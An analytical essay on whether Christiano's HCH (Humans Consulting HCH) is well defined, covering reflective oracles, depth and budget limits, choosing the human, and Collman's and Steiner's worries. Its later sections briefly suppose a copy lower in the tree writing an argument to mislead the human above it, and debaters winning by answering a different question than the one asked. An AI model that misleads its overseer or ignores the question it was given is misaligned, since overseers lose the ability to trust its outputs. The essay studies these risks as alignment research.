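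The same problem affects replies to different questions. Suppose H asks whether to take the coastal or inland route to the airport, and then asks where to stop for lunch. Half of her copies prefer each route, and each copy recommends a café on its preferred route. If the two answers are drawn independently, the café will be on the other route half the time. A table with one distribution per question doesn't record which answers belong together, so the table alone can't determine what H will read.

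H can control some of this herself. She can include the first reply in her second question, so that the copy who recommends a café knows the route. If the machine draws each reply independently, she can ask once and keep the reply. If it gives the same reply whenever a question is repeated, she can number her requests, because "request 2" is a different message with its own row. But these are again habits of a particular H, which the definition doesn't require.

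### Reflective oracles

Christiano worked on a more formal version of this circularity the year before he defined HCH. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano set out to describe programs that reason about one another. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other to learn its choice, neither ever finishes.

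They solve this with an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that a program can query for an immediate answer. A query to their oracle O consists of a program M and a number p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query O. The oracle is reflective if it satisfies these conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
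- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either, at random if need be.

The last condition prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program M queries O about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the reply. Let x be the probability that O answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, then 1 − x is above 1/2 and O must always answer 1, which would make x equal to 1. If x is above 1/2, O must always answer 0, which would make x equal to 0. So x must be 1/2, which means M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which O may randomise. M resembles the H who could see p and contradict it, except that O does not reveal when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

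Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists using Kakutani's theorem, which allows a map to assign a set of points to each point. They can't use Brouwer's theorem, which requires a continuous map, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability passes p. Kakutani's theorem says that some point belongs to the set assigned to it if each set is non-empty and convex and the map has a closed graph, which roughly means that the sets can't suddenly lose points in the limit.

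In the proof, a "point" is a guess at two lists of probabilities: how likely O is to answer 1 to each query, and how likely each program is to output 1. The map assigns to each guess a set of acceptable revisions. In a revision, O's probability of answering 1 to a query is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is equal. The map has a closed graph because the last case allows the whole interval. A program's revised probability is calculated by looking one step ahead in its computation, and averaging over the outcomes if that step is a coin flip or a query to O. A guess that is one of its own acceptable revisions describes a reflective oracle. Since there are infinitely many programs, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

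The paper also gives a more elementary proof for a finite set of queries, where each program makes a bounded number of calls and only queries O about members of the set. As with H, the probability of each output is then a polynomial. The proof turns these polynomials into payoffs in a game and uses the fact that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. With n queries and at most B calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players. One player stands for each query, nB more imitate up to B separate calls on each query, and the remaining nB only force those imitations to match the original. The game needs the imitations because the paper assumes that calls are independent even when the query is the same. Formalising this kind of self-reference therefore required deciding whether repeated calls are independent, which HCH leaves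 open.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) likewise assumes fresh randomness on each call. One of the proofs requires repeated requests to receive the same reply, so the program stores the first reply and reuses it.

### Why many oracles qualify

Now take a program M that queries O about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the reply unchanged. If x is the probability that O answers 1, M also outputs 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, O must always answer 1, so x is 1, and if x is below 1/2, O must always answer 0, so x is 0. If x is exactly 1/2, O may answer randomly, so 1/2 is also a solution. The solutions 0, 1/2 and 1 are the same as for the majority vote.

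Each of the three is part of a complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that you can fix O's answers to some queries in advance and still find consistent answers to all the others. They use this to show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. For example, if two friends want to meet at one of two equally good cafés, there is an oracle under which both go to the first, another under which both go to the second, and another under which each tosses a coin.

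Programs that may never halt allow even more choice. In the version of the definition that covers them, O treats each program as if it output 1 with some probability q. This q must be at least the probability that the program really outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. If the program never outputs anything, q can be any number from 0 to 1. The Hugh who passes every question on has the same range of solutions.

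*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a reflective oracle as one that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for players who reason about one another. This is true once all the players have the same oracle, but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one they have. Kusum also fixes one oracle at the start, and the class of hypotheses studied depends on that choice. A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concerns a related oracle for agents that predict a world containing themselves. It states that at least one such oracle exists for each of a broad class of prior probability distributions, but not that there is only one.

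One could define HCH by naming a particular oracle, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how to construct one. Its algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage k, it considers tables of approximate answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each program for k steps, discards any table that already breaks the rules, and looks for ways to extend the rest. The algorithm's answers converge on a reflective oracle, though nobody can tell at any given time how close they are. The original construction covers programs that output 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to larger alphabets, which is closer to an H who writes text.

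This would give HCH a definite set of answers. But the algorithm starts from an arbitrary choice between tables, and its result may also depend on the order in which someone listed the queries. Those choices have nothing to do with H's judgment, yet they could determine whether the H who takes a majority of three ends up certain of "yes" or "no".

### HCH as a human with a bounded oracle

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has proposed modelling HCH as a human with access to a reflective oracle. He thinks a full reflective oracle is too powerful for a realistic HCH, since H could ask for the output of any computation, however large. He compares this to logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from what one knows. The comparison is not quite exact, because Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles can't be used to decide whether programs halt. H could find out the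 output of any program that halts, but not always whether a given program halts.

Demski therefore gives H a bounded reflective oracle, which limits how long each program may run, just as some versions of HCH give H an hour per question. It also limits the size of the tree of calls that a program can set off, just as some versions give H a fixed number of consultations to divide among her copies. HCH is then a program that simulates H with this oracle, which H uses only to call further simulations of herself. Demski adds that H could carry out by hand the steps of any program with a bounded oracle, consulting a copy whenever the program makes a query. He concludes that HCH and the bounded oracle are interchangeable.

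The match isn't exact, though. If a copy of H works through a program and reports its output, H learns the result of one draw. The oracle compares a probability with a threshold, and H could only estimate that probability by asking many times. The difference is large for very small probabilities. In *resource limited reflective oracles*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a program generates a random string and tests whether it solves a problem. A single query with a tiny threshold then reveals whether any string would pass the test. H could read a million independent draws without seeing a solution that turns up once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

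The same post explains why limiting each program's running time as a function of its input isn't enough. Suppose a program simulates a long computation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, asks the oracle what the same program would output with a limit of 2ⁿ steps. Every program in the chain keeps to its own limit, but each gives the next one exponentially more time, so the chain can complete any computation that halts. To prevent this, the post allows a program to query the oracle only about programs whose limit is no larger than its own.

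The wording "no larger" is important because it allows calls between programs with equal bounds. In the comments on Demski's proposal, someone asked whether a bounded oracle can only reach programs that use smaller bounded oracles. That restriction would be a problem for Demski because he was comparing HCH with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market of trading programs. In his version, the market and the traders consult each other. If every call had to go to a program with a smaller bound, the traders couldn't consult the market.

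The post's rule lets two programs with equal bounds query the oracle about each other. According to the post, an equilibrium still exists because there are only finitely many queries of the permitted length. A reader commented that this proof didn't seem rigorous, but expected it to work. The elementary theorem in *Reflective Oracles* appears to fill the gap. It covers a finite set of queries with a bounded number of calls, which is what remains if programs that run too long or make forbidden queries are cut off with a default output.

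If a copy's resources only have to be "no larger" than those of the H who consults her, H can ask the copy her own question, and the majority vote still has three solutions. If the copy's resources must be "smaller", every chain of consultations ends, and HCH has only one solution, provided that H's behaviour at the end of each chain and the rule for repeated draws are both fixed. Demski's allowance of consultations meets this stricter condition if each consultation uses up some of it.

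But the stricter rule changes what HCH is. Demski describes HCH as an idealised fixed point, so a human consulting HCH is just HCH. With a shrinking allowance, an H who has 100 consultations may ask a copy who has at most 99. The machine she consults then gives the answers she would give with less help than she has, whereas Christiano's machine gives the answers she would give with access to that same machine.

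## What do limits on time, calls and depth settle?

The simplest shrinking allowance is a fixed number of levels. Choose a policy T₀ that lists the leaf answers, which are the replies a copy gets at the bottom of the tree, where consultation stops. Then let H consult T₀, let the copy above consult the policy that results, and so on:

T₁ = F(T₀), T₂ = F(T₁), T₃ = F(T₂), …

In general, Tₙ₊₁ = F(Tₙ). This isn't circular, because each policy depends only on the one before it. Once F is fixed, every choice of T₀ and depth n gives exactly one Tₙ, even if H is foolish or just asks the same question she was given. Depth limits therefore remove the problem of missing and multiple solutions, but the definition then needs a depth and a leaf policy, which Christiano's description of HCH doesn't include.

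### What the copies at the bottom read

The most natural leaf answer is whatever H can produce alone. Rafael Harth's *a guide to iterated amplification and debate* describes a training process that starts with a woman, Hannah, who answers questions unaided. A model learns to imitate her, a second model learns to imitate Hannah with the first model's help, and each further round adds a level. Other leaf answers are possible. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* includes a scheme in which each worker in a chain revises the previous worker's partial answer, and the first worker receives the placeholder "init". In *resource limited reflective oracles*, the oracle may return anything once a query breaks the limits, so the leaf answers are unspecified.

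Even "H alone" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether a copy at the bottom knows she is there. If she isn't told, she finds out only when she asks for help and gets none, and by then she may have spent half her time on a plan that depended on help. Telling her at the start how many levels remain would be fairer, and each worker in Ought's chain similarly gets the number of calls left. But H may then answer "Is lemma A true?" differently with three levels left than with two, which is the same problem as with the stack of earlier questions.

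A count like this makes H's queries well founded, with the number of remaining levels as the rank. The earlier proof that well-founded queries have one solution then applies, but the machine now keeps the queries well founded, whereas before H had to.

Chess programs make a similar compromise. They can't search to the end of every game, so they search a certain number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning in the positions they reach. The resulting evaluation is definite, but it depends on those estimates and may change if the program searches one move further.

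### Loops with a bottom

The habits that left the equation with several solutions, or none, all give definite answers in a depth-limited tree. The table shows what happens as the tree gets deeper.

| What H does | Leaf answer | Answers at levels 1, 2, 3, … | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a factor of 15 | 2 | 3, 3, 3, … | 3 |
| Searches for a factor of 15 | 4 | 5, 5, 5, … | 5 |
| Searches for a factor of 15 | 6 | 7, 8, 9, … | 3, from level 10 |
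| Searches for a factor of 9 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, … | 3, from level 6 |
| Searches for a factor of 7 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, … | A cycle of five numbers |
| Says the opposite | "Yes" | "No", "yes", "no", … | A cycle of two answers |

When the question asks for a factor of 15, which of the two solutions HCH gives depends on the leaf answer. If H always says the opposite of the answer it receives, HCH's answer also depends on the depth. A tree with ten levels gives the same answer as the leaf, and a tree with eleven gives the other one, so the answers don't converge as the depth increases.

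The unlimited procedure never halts when it searches for a factor of 9, but with six or more levels it answers 3 whatever the leaf answer is. The copies now have to search for the factor, and each level tries only one more number. For the product of two primes with a hundred digits each, a search that starts from 2 would need about 10⁹⁹ levels or more.

Random answers can make the tree very sensitive to its leaves. Suppose again that H goes by the majority of three independent replies, and that the tree has ten levels above the leaves. The top answers "yes" about 92% of the time if the leaves do so 51% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if the leaves do so 49% of the time. The voting amplifies a slight lean in the leaves even though no copy knows anything about the question.

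### Why the answers end in a cycle

For a deterministic H with finitely many messages, the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … always ends in a cycle. As on the infinite chain, there are only finitely many policies, so one must eventually recur, and each policy determines the next. The trees reach a solution of Christiano's equation, T = F(T), exactly when the cycle contains a single policy. Loops on separate questions can combine into a longer cycle. If H says the opposite on one question and searches for a factor of 7 on another, the whole table repeats only every ten levels.

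The argument guarantees only that the cycle begins within Mᴹ levels, the number of policies when there are M possible messages. For gigabyte messages, that bound is too large to give any useful idea of when the cycle begins. The argument also fails for random answers, because there are infinitely many probability distributions. If the leaves answer "yes" 60% of the time and H always reverses the answer it receives, the levels above alternate between 40% and 60%. They never get closer to 1/2, the equation's only solution.

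### Four separate budgets

A limit on HCH can apply to the time each copy has, the number of calls each copy may make, the number of levels, or the number of calls in the whole tree, and each kind of limit has a different effect.

Limits on each copy's time and calls don't limit the depth of the tree. A Hugh with one hour and one call can use that call to pass his question to another Hugh, who can do the same. So the equation that defines HCH may have no solution or several, even after we fix the human and her thinking time, the two parameters in Harth's comment on Christiano's post.

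A limit on total calls bounds the tree. Ought writes f(x, n) for a process that works on task x with at most n calls to H, who has 15 minutes per call. Ought identifies HCH with the case where n is unbounded. Since every level uses at least one call, a limit of n calls also means at most n levels. But the limit doesn't determine the tree's shape. With 100 calls, the tree could be a chain of 100 copies of H, or one copy that consults 99 others, none of whom consult anyone.

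In Ought's description, H divides up these calls. Each copy of H has a budget. When she asks a sub-question, she sets the most that the copy answering it may use, and when the reply arrives, the machine deducts what that copy used from her budget. Ought takes this method from Christiano's implementation of ALBA, an early version of his training plan.

In the lemma example, suppose Hugh has 100 calls left and allows up to 60 for lemma A. If A uses 45, he has 55 left for B and C. If he misjudges A and allows only 20, he may get back a report of failure, even though A has a proof and he had enough calls to find it. The same sub-question can have different answers under different budgets, so a policy needs a separate row for each pair of question and budget. HCH's answer about the conjecture now depends partly on how well Hugh can guess a lemma's difficulty before anyone has tried to prove it.

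One budget can sometimes substitute for another. A typical chess position has around thirty legal moves, so an H with ten calls can't ask about each one. She can split the moves into three groups and ask three copies to find the best move in each. Those copies have enough calls to ask about every move in their group. But each move ahead now uses two levels instead of one, so with the same depth H can look only about half as far ahead.

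### Why H's clock has to stop

A time limit for each copy makes sense only if H's clock stops while she waits for an answer. As Ought points out, if sub-calls took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the top copy's time limit, which would defeat the purpose of asking for help. Suppose the top copy has a day and every copy puts ten questions to the machine, one after another. Each copy below her could have at most 2.4 hours, each copy below those 14 minutes, and a copy at the tenth level less than a tenth of a millisecond. Harth therefore includes frozen time in his account of HCH, so that time stops for H when she asks a question and the reply seems to her to arrive immediately.

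An experiment with real workers can't freeze a person the way a thought experiment can. Ought lists three ways to imitate the freeze. The simplest is to stop the worker's timer while she waits for answers. Her official time is still 15 minutes, but she can keep thinking about the problem while the timer is stopped, so she gets extra time whenever the tree below her is slow.

Ought prefers to stop the timer and also change the worker. One person works until the first sub-call, another takes over when the reply arrives, and a third takes over after the next sub-call. Nobody gets extra time to think, but any thoughts a worker didn't write down are lost. Ought thinks this loss is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes.

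H's remaining option is to write a simple program in advance that combines the replies. H then never has to wait, but can't think further once they arrive. If the machine disproves lemma B, Hugh can't look for a replacement himself. His program has to provide for that case, for example by handing the whole problem to a new copy.

Each of these arrangements changes F. A person who has thought for an extra week, a relay of people with notes, and a person who never sees the replies will often answer differently from an H whose time stopped. So an experiment with real workers is evidence about HCH only to the extent that these differences don't matter for the task.

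### Ten levels, ten calls, one day

The commenter cousin_it found it hard to have intuitions about HCH without limits, and asked Christiano what the hardest problem is that HCH could solve with ten levels of humans. Each human would have one day to think and could make ten queries to the next level.

If every copy uses all of her queries, there is one copy at the top, ten at the next level, a hundred at the one after that, and 10⁹ at the bottom. The total is

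1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million person-years. Nine tenths of this work happens at the bottom, where nobody can ask for help. The time that passes outside depends on how the copies ask their questions. If each copy waits for one reply before asking the next question, the single day of the copy at the top is spread over the whole three million years. If each copy sends all ten questions together, the tree can finish in about ten days, but nobody can use one reply to decide what to ask next.

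Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but he guessed that the tree would be "in the ballpark" of going from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He assumed that copies could use pointers, short references to data that a copy can pass on without reading the data. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

In the thread, cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for the people at each level. Christiano didn't answer there. The objection is serious, because three million person-years in the tree are very different from a research field that lasts three million years, since no copy ever has more than a day's experience of the problem. The copy at the top has to understand ten replies and write up the theory within her day, and if she starts without calculus,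 so does everyone who might teach her. Christiano might still be right, since a good enough division of the work could leave each copy with something she can learn in a day. But he didn't describe such a division, so his figure is an intuition about what the tree can do.

Even this unusually concrete example isn't a complete definition. It fixes the time, the number of calls and the depth, but leaves open whether the copies know which level they are on and what response a copy at the bottom gets if she tries to use one of her ten queries.

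### Do the answers settle as budgets grow?

A defender of HCH could reply that these are mere details. If the answer is the same at 50 levels and at every greater depth, nobody needs to choose a depth, and HCH's answer is the one all those trees give. Mathematicians likewise don't have to say how many digits of the decimal expansion count as π.

This defence works for a question q only if H's answers to q stop changing beyond some depth, and stop at the same answer for every leaf policy that someone could reasonably choose. An H who always says the opposite fails the first condition. An H who searches for a factor of 15 meets the first but fails the second, because she settles on 3 or 5 depending on the leaf policy.

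Both things are true if the tree for q halts before it reaches the leaves. If the longest chain of consultations below q has h steps, every policy from Tₕ₊₁ onwards gives the same answer to q, because no copy in the tree reads a leaf answer. This adds a depth to the earlier result about halting trees. It assumes that nobody tells the copies how many levels remain, since an H who knows she has more help available may use it.

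Answers can also settle when the tree never halts, provided that mistakes shrink on the way up. In the earlier majority vote, H sees the right answer, "yes", unaided with probability e. If e is 1/5, the leaf answers hardly matter. Even if every leaf says "no", the probability of "yes" reaches about 99.7% after ten levels and approaches 1 as the tree deepens. If e is only 1/10, the leaf answers do matter. The probability of "yes" never rises above 1/6 if every leaf says "no", but it approaches 1 if the leaves say "yes" half the time.

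If H makes fewer than 0.9 consultations on average for every question, whatever replies she gets, her answers are guaranteed to settle, even if they are random. Changing the leaf answers can then affect her answer only through a reply she reads, so the largest possible effect shrinks by at least a tenth with each level. After 50 levels it is at most about half a percentage point. But such a tree contains fewer than ten copies on average, which isn't much of an improvement on one person. In the tree with ten calls per copy, settling has to come from how H uses her replies or from sub-questions that get easier.

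All of this holds H's time fixed while the depth grows. Letting her time grow as well is harder to justify, because each increase gives a new F and so a new sequence of trees. A person given more and more time may also keep changing her mind instead of approaching a final opinion, and her lifespan limits how long she can think.

The answers to some questions shouldn't settle as the budget grows. If H is asked for the largest prime number she can find, a bigger budget should always give a bigger number. The guarantee that Ought would like for its systems allows for this, because it concerns how good a solution is. For any task and any "achievable" quality, some finite amount of computation should be enough to reach that quality. This would be very useful for building such a system, but it is too weak to define HCH's answer. Two good solutions can recommend different things, and a tree that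 reaches a given quality with 1,000 calls might fall below it with 2,000. Ought presents the guarantee as a goal and doesn't prove it.

Christiano's post also contains no proof that the answers settle. One obstacle is that any proof would need a mathematical description of how H responds to the replies she reads. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* makes the related point that analysing such schemes requires a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and that there was no existing model of agents under which something like HCH would work. Without such a model, the toy cases show what could happen, but not which of them a real person resembles.

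Settling could also be a sign of failure. Harth's guide points out that performance might stall at some level of difficulty if H can't break the next harder kind of question into questions that the level below can answer. Extra levels would then change nothing, so the exact depth wouldn't matter, but HCH's stable answer could be something like "I could not make progress". A defender who also wants HCH to produce general relativity needs the trees to keep improving until they can do that, and only then settle.

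## Which human is copied, in what state and under which instructions?

The results so far all depend on how H behaves, which Christiano's definition leaves open. To settle how H behaves, someone has to specify whom to copy and when, the person's mood and knowledge at that moment, the room they work in, what they are told about their situation, and whether H is one person or several.

### What the letter H hides

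The choice of person affects what the tree can do. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky says that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", but he doubts that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. The choice can also affect the answer when ability isn't the issue. If a town asks whether to spend a bequest on a clinic or a concert hall, a nurse and a cellist may still disagree after thinking about it with unlimited help.

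H may not be human. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, warns against picturing humans in the boxes of the tree. It recommends picturing a "corrigible" assistant instead, meaning an AI system that tries to help its operator and keeps checking whether it is doing so. Zhu's example of a starting point is a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia, and there is no reason to expect its answers to match Hugh's.

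The moment of copying matters because people change their minds. Suppose Hugh reads a book on Monday night that turns him against the death penalty. A machine that imitates him as he was before he read it will still defend the death penalty on Tuesday, when Hugh himself no longer would. The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a single session. By the time Hugh asks his second question, he has read the reply to his first, but the copy who receives the second question hasn't. The machine therefore answers as Hugh would have when he first sat down, which may not be how he would answer now.

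If Hugh has just had a frightening flight, he may tell his sister to take the train to Lisbon. Asking more copies won't correct for his nerves, because every copy has just had the same flight. Copies also share gaps in knowledge, as in the earlier example where they all start without calculus. In the FAQ, Zhu asks how such copies could design a rocket. An H who knows calculus can work out the fuel herself, but Zhu thinks the chances of copies without calculus depend on what they can pass to one another.

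Reference material in the room can make up for some of H's ignorance. Without it, H may get the mass of Mars wrong, as in Christiano's earlier essay. An encyclopedia on the shelf corrects this for every copy, but it also exposes every copy to the same misprints. If the room has a clock, it shows the same time when each copy starts, so "Is it dark outside?" is a question about the moment of copying.

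What H is told about her situation can change her answer even when her beliefs about the subject stay the same. She will guess which of two mushrooms is edible if she thinks she is taking a quiz, but write "I don't know" if she thinks somebody is about to eat one. But a note on her desk can't accurately identify which copy she is, because every copy finds the same note.

If H is a group, it needs a rule for reaching decisions, and that rule can make its answer depend on how it splits up a question. Suppose H is a committee of three that decides by majority, and each member wants to build a bridge only if it would be both cheap and safe. The first member thinks it would be both, the second thinks it would be cheap but unsafe, and the third thinks it would be safe but expensive. If they vote on the bridge directly, they reject it by two to one. If they instead put "Is it cheap?" and "Is it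 safe?" to the machine, the committees below answer "yes" to each by two to one, and a top committee that accepts both replies decides to build. One person with consistent views would reach the same decision either way. A group is a realistic choice of H, because anyone who tried to approximate HCH would probably use a team of researchers with software and outside advisers. For this reason, one commenter on a later review of the scheme suggested reading the H as "human process".

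### "Suitably prudent and wise"

Christiano's post includes one condition on the human. He hopes that, at least "when the human is suitably prudent and wise", the trainable versions of HCH will be as capable as the AI systems behind them and will agree with the person's enlightened judgment. His Arbital version has the same words. This condition isn't part of the definition of HCH, so a reckless Hugh has an HCH too.

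Christiano then says that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He leaves open whether a prudent human can make it both capable and likely to reflect her interests.

Suppose H asks for a reactor design and receives a 300-page argument for an unfamiliar one. A guarded H uses only the parts she can check, so she discards most of the argument and recommends something conventional. A trusting H accepts the conclusion and builds on it. She ends up with a better reactor than the guarded H if the argument is sound, but she passes on damage that the guarded H avoids if it contains a subtle error or if something lower in the tree wrote it to mislead her. There are many degrees of caution between these two, and each gives a different F. "Prudent" therefore covers a range of consultation maps, and HCH's answer about the reactor may change within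 that range.

Defining "enlightened judgment" as HCH may also be circular. If HCH deserves that name only when H is wise, then someone has to judge who is wise, and that looks like the kind of judgment HCH was meant to define.

I don't think the circularity is as bad as it sounds. Patients choose surgeons without knowing surgery, and recognising a sensible person is much easier than working out what she would conclude after centuries of assisted thought. A modest judgment at the start could therefore lead to a far better one at the end. But the first judgment is still informal, and two reasonable people could judge differently and get different answers.

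Letting HCH choose H doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we ask Ann's HCH who would be the wisest person to copy, then ask that person's HCH the same question, and so on. If Ann's HCH names Ben and Ben's names Ann, the process never settles. If each names its own human, the process settles immediately on whoever we started with. These are the same two problems that T = F(T) had, but now they arise in choosing H.

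Adam Shimi sees the human as the main obstacle to defining HCH formally. Christiano treats this human as a black box, so anything he wants to prove depends on guarantees that she is "cooperative", "intelligent" or "reasonable". Shimi thinks formalising those words is arguably as hard as formalising good judgment or human values.

This is a serious obstacle to proving that HCH's answers are good. It is less of an obstacle to defining HCH, since one can identify H by pointing to her (this woman, in this room, at noon on this date) without saying what she is like. Uniqueness requires a guarantee about her behaviour, for example that she only asks smaller questions. Such a guarantee is much easier to state formally than "reasonable", but identifying H doesn't show that she meets it.

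### Her own judgment, or a procedure prepared in advance

Once we have chosen the person and the room, we still have to decide what her job is, and people who discuss HCH have had very different jobs in mind.

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, describes three versions of HCH. In the first, Bob takes the job through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He reads a question in ordinary language, thinks briefly, asks whatever sub-questions seem useful and writes an answer. In the second, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each query, they list the sub-questions to ask and write a little code that combines the replies. A lookup table containing this work then takes the place of the human in HCH.

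Saunders's third case combines the two. Alice's team writes a manual on how to break questions down, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. Bob is needed only because the full table would be too big to write out. Saunders compares this to translation, where a trained person can translate any ten-word English sentence into German, even though nobody could list the translations of all such sentences.

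Saunders thinks the first picture misleads people about why HCH might be safe. It is somewhat reassuring if Bob is well-intentioned and reasons in a human way, but Saunders would find it hard to trust such a system as it grew, because it might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. He puts more hope in the design work that Alice's team does beforehand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's challenges understands Christiano's approach similarly. In this reading, the copies' good intentions guarantee only that none of them is trying to sabotage the system. The rest of the system's safety comes from careful thought in advance about how the copies should act, possibly set out in a form that a lookup table could run.

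The same Bob has a different policy in each job, and this matters for the definition. Suppose he receives the question "Can I take these two medicines together?" Using his own judgment, he notices that the question doesn't mention the patient's age and writes "Ask a pharmacist". Following the manual, he asks the machine for known interactions between the two, gets an empty list, and writes "yes", as the manual requires when the list is empty. Bob's brain and room are the same in both cases, except for the manual and his promise to follow it.

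The prepared procedure is the easiest version of HCH to prove well defined, and it contains no human. Its 100 million queries are written out with the sub-questions listed under each, so a computer can follow every link and check that no query leads back to itself. If the check succeeds and every sub-question has its own row, the queries are well founded and HCH has exactly one solution. Nobody can run such a check on Bob's unaided judgment.

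This version also has the weakest claim to be anyone's considered judgment. Yudkowsky argues this using John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The man can't express his own taste in restaurant orders, because he doesn't know what he is ordering. Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers while nobody has a view of the whole, which Yudkowsky called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that if good people operate the parts of a machine they don't understand, their goodness doesn't carry over to what the machine does. He adds that letting them break the rules doesn't help, because they can't tell when they should.

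Christiano replied that he doesn't rely on goodness adding up in this way. He wants to start from weak agents that aren't doing anything harmful and combine them without introducing harmful optimisation. That may be a good plan for building a safe system. But if any competent clerk could replace H without changing the answers, then the manual determines them, and they aren't H's enlightened judgment.

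In practice, the manual won't settle everything either. A reader objected that a prepared table would require researchers to solve every problem of reasoning in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but added that a human with a manual can still cope with surprises, such as a mistyped question that isn't in the table. But if Bob may repair a question or overrule a page that seems wrong, his answers again depend on when he thinks doing so is justified. The manual therefore reduces the influence of his character on F but doesn't remove it.

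### Answering a more important question

An H with excellent values may not answer the question she receives. Joe Collman makes this argument about debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who picks a winner. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, he imagines a debate over the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes something people could do immediately to make a global catastrophe less likely, and argues that rewarding his answer would be best for the world.

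Collman assumes a judge who cares about consequences. The judge is instructed to pick the better answer to the question, but she wants to know which decision would do the most good. Sufficiently capable debaters always have something enormously valuable to offer her, and it will rarely be related to the question. She also knows that her choice trains the systems, so picking one debater's answer gets her more answers like it. Collman is at least 99% confident that this is a problem for perfectly played debates with such judges, but much less sure how soon it would appear in practice.

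Shimi notes that the same reasoning applies to HCH if H is an altruist. A commenter on the later review gives an extreme example in which H is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that writing "42" will save the world and writing anything else will doom it. In that case, an HCH that shares our values writes "42".

Collman's argument is about debate and needs some changes to apply to HCH, where he himself calls the implications less clear-cut. It relies partly on the judge wanting to influence future training, but the definition of HCH involves no training. He also assumes a tight limit on the length of answers, so that a direct answer uses up space. If the limit is a few words, answering the question does conflict with using the output to save the world. If it is one gigabyte, H can write "4" in the first byte and use the rest to save the world, and the two aims compete mostly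 for the reader's attention.

An altruistic H can make the tree work or make it useless, depending on what the note on her desk leads her to believe about her position. If a copy receives lemma Aa and thinks that she has one chance to address humanity, she may well write about pandemics, and then the copy above her never gets a proof. But if she knows that thousands of copies are working on something important and that one of them needs this lemma, the most useful thing she can do is prove it.

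None of this makes HCH ambiguous. If H would write the same urgent message whatever the question, then the only solution is the table T with that message in every row. The message looks like the "universal answer" from the discussion of fixed points, but here each copy writes it on her own without having read it anywhere. However, the assumption that T(q) is H's judgment about q is false in this case.

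One could choose a different H, someone who sticks to the question no matter what. Collman considers this for debate under the name "Kant 2.0". He worries that a clever enough argument might talk such a person out of her rule, and that we might not want her values to shape the other answers. He compares it to asking what time to have lunch in a building that is on fire. He thinks a person who still prefers the answer "One o'clock" is very rare and isn't someone whose values should have much influence. The later review calls only for a "meek" research assistant that works on whatever it receives. This is coherent, but it requires either a person who behaves unlike most thoughtful people or answers that depart from what the person would really write.

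### Patterns that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner worries about what happens to ordinary human habits in HCH, where messages pass through many copies of one person. He borrows the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems, and uses it to mean a small set of messages such that a person who reads one will write another from the same set. His example is very sad text. If a sad question leads H to write sad sub-questions, the copies of H who receive them will do the same, and so on down the tree.

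The first sub-questions are the simplest example of this. Until H has read a reply, what she asks depends only on the question she received. Write g(q) for the first thing she asks on receiving q. The copy that receives g(q) first asks g(g(q)), the next one first asks g(g(g(q))), and so on until a copy asks nothing. A tone or a way of framing the problem can persist through every question in the chain, even if the chain ends as it should.

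Answers travelling upwards are harder to analyse, because each copy combines several replies with her own question. Steiner therefore describes "probable attractors", which persist from one copy to the next with high probability. If a framing has a 95% chance of surviving each level, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten levels but only about an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

A pattern lasts longer if H, on reading a slightly altered version, naturally responds in a way that restores it. Steiner therefore thinks that a finely tuned brainwashing message would make a terrible attractor, since a small copying error could destroy it. He expects durable patterns to look like exaggerated ordinary human nature. His guesses include a way of framing the problem, a convincing argument for working on something else, an emotional style, a joke that everyone wants to share and a seductive conspiracy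 theory. He presents these as speculation, and no experiment has tested them on a tree of this kind.

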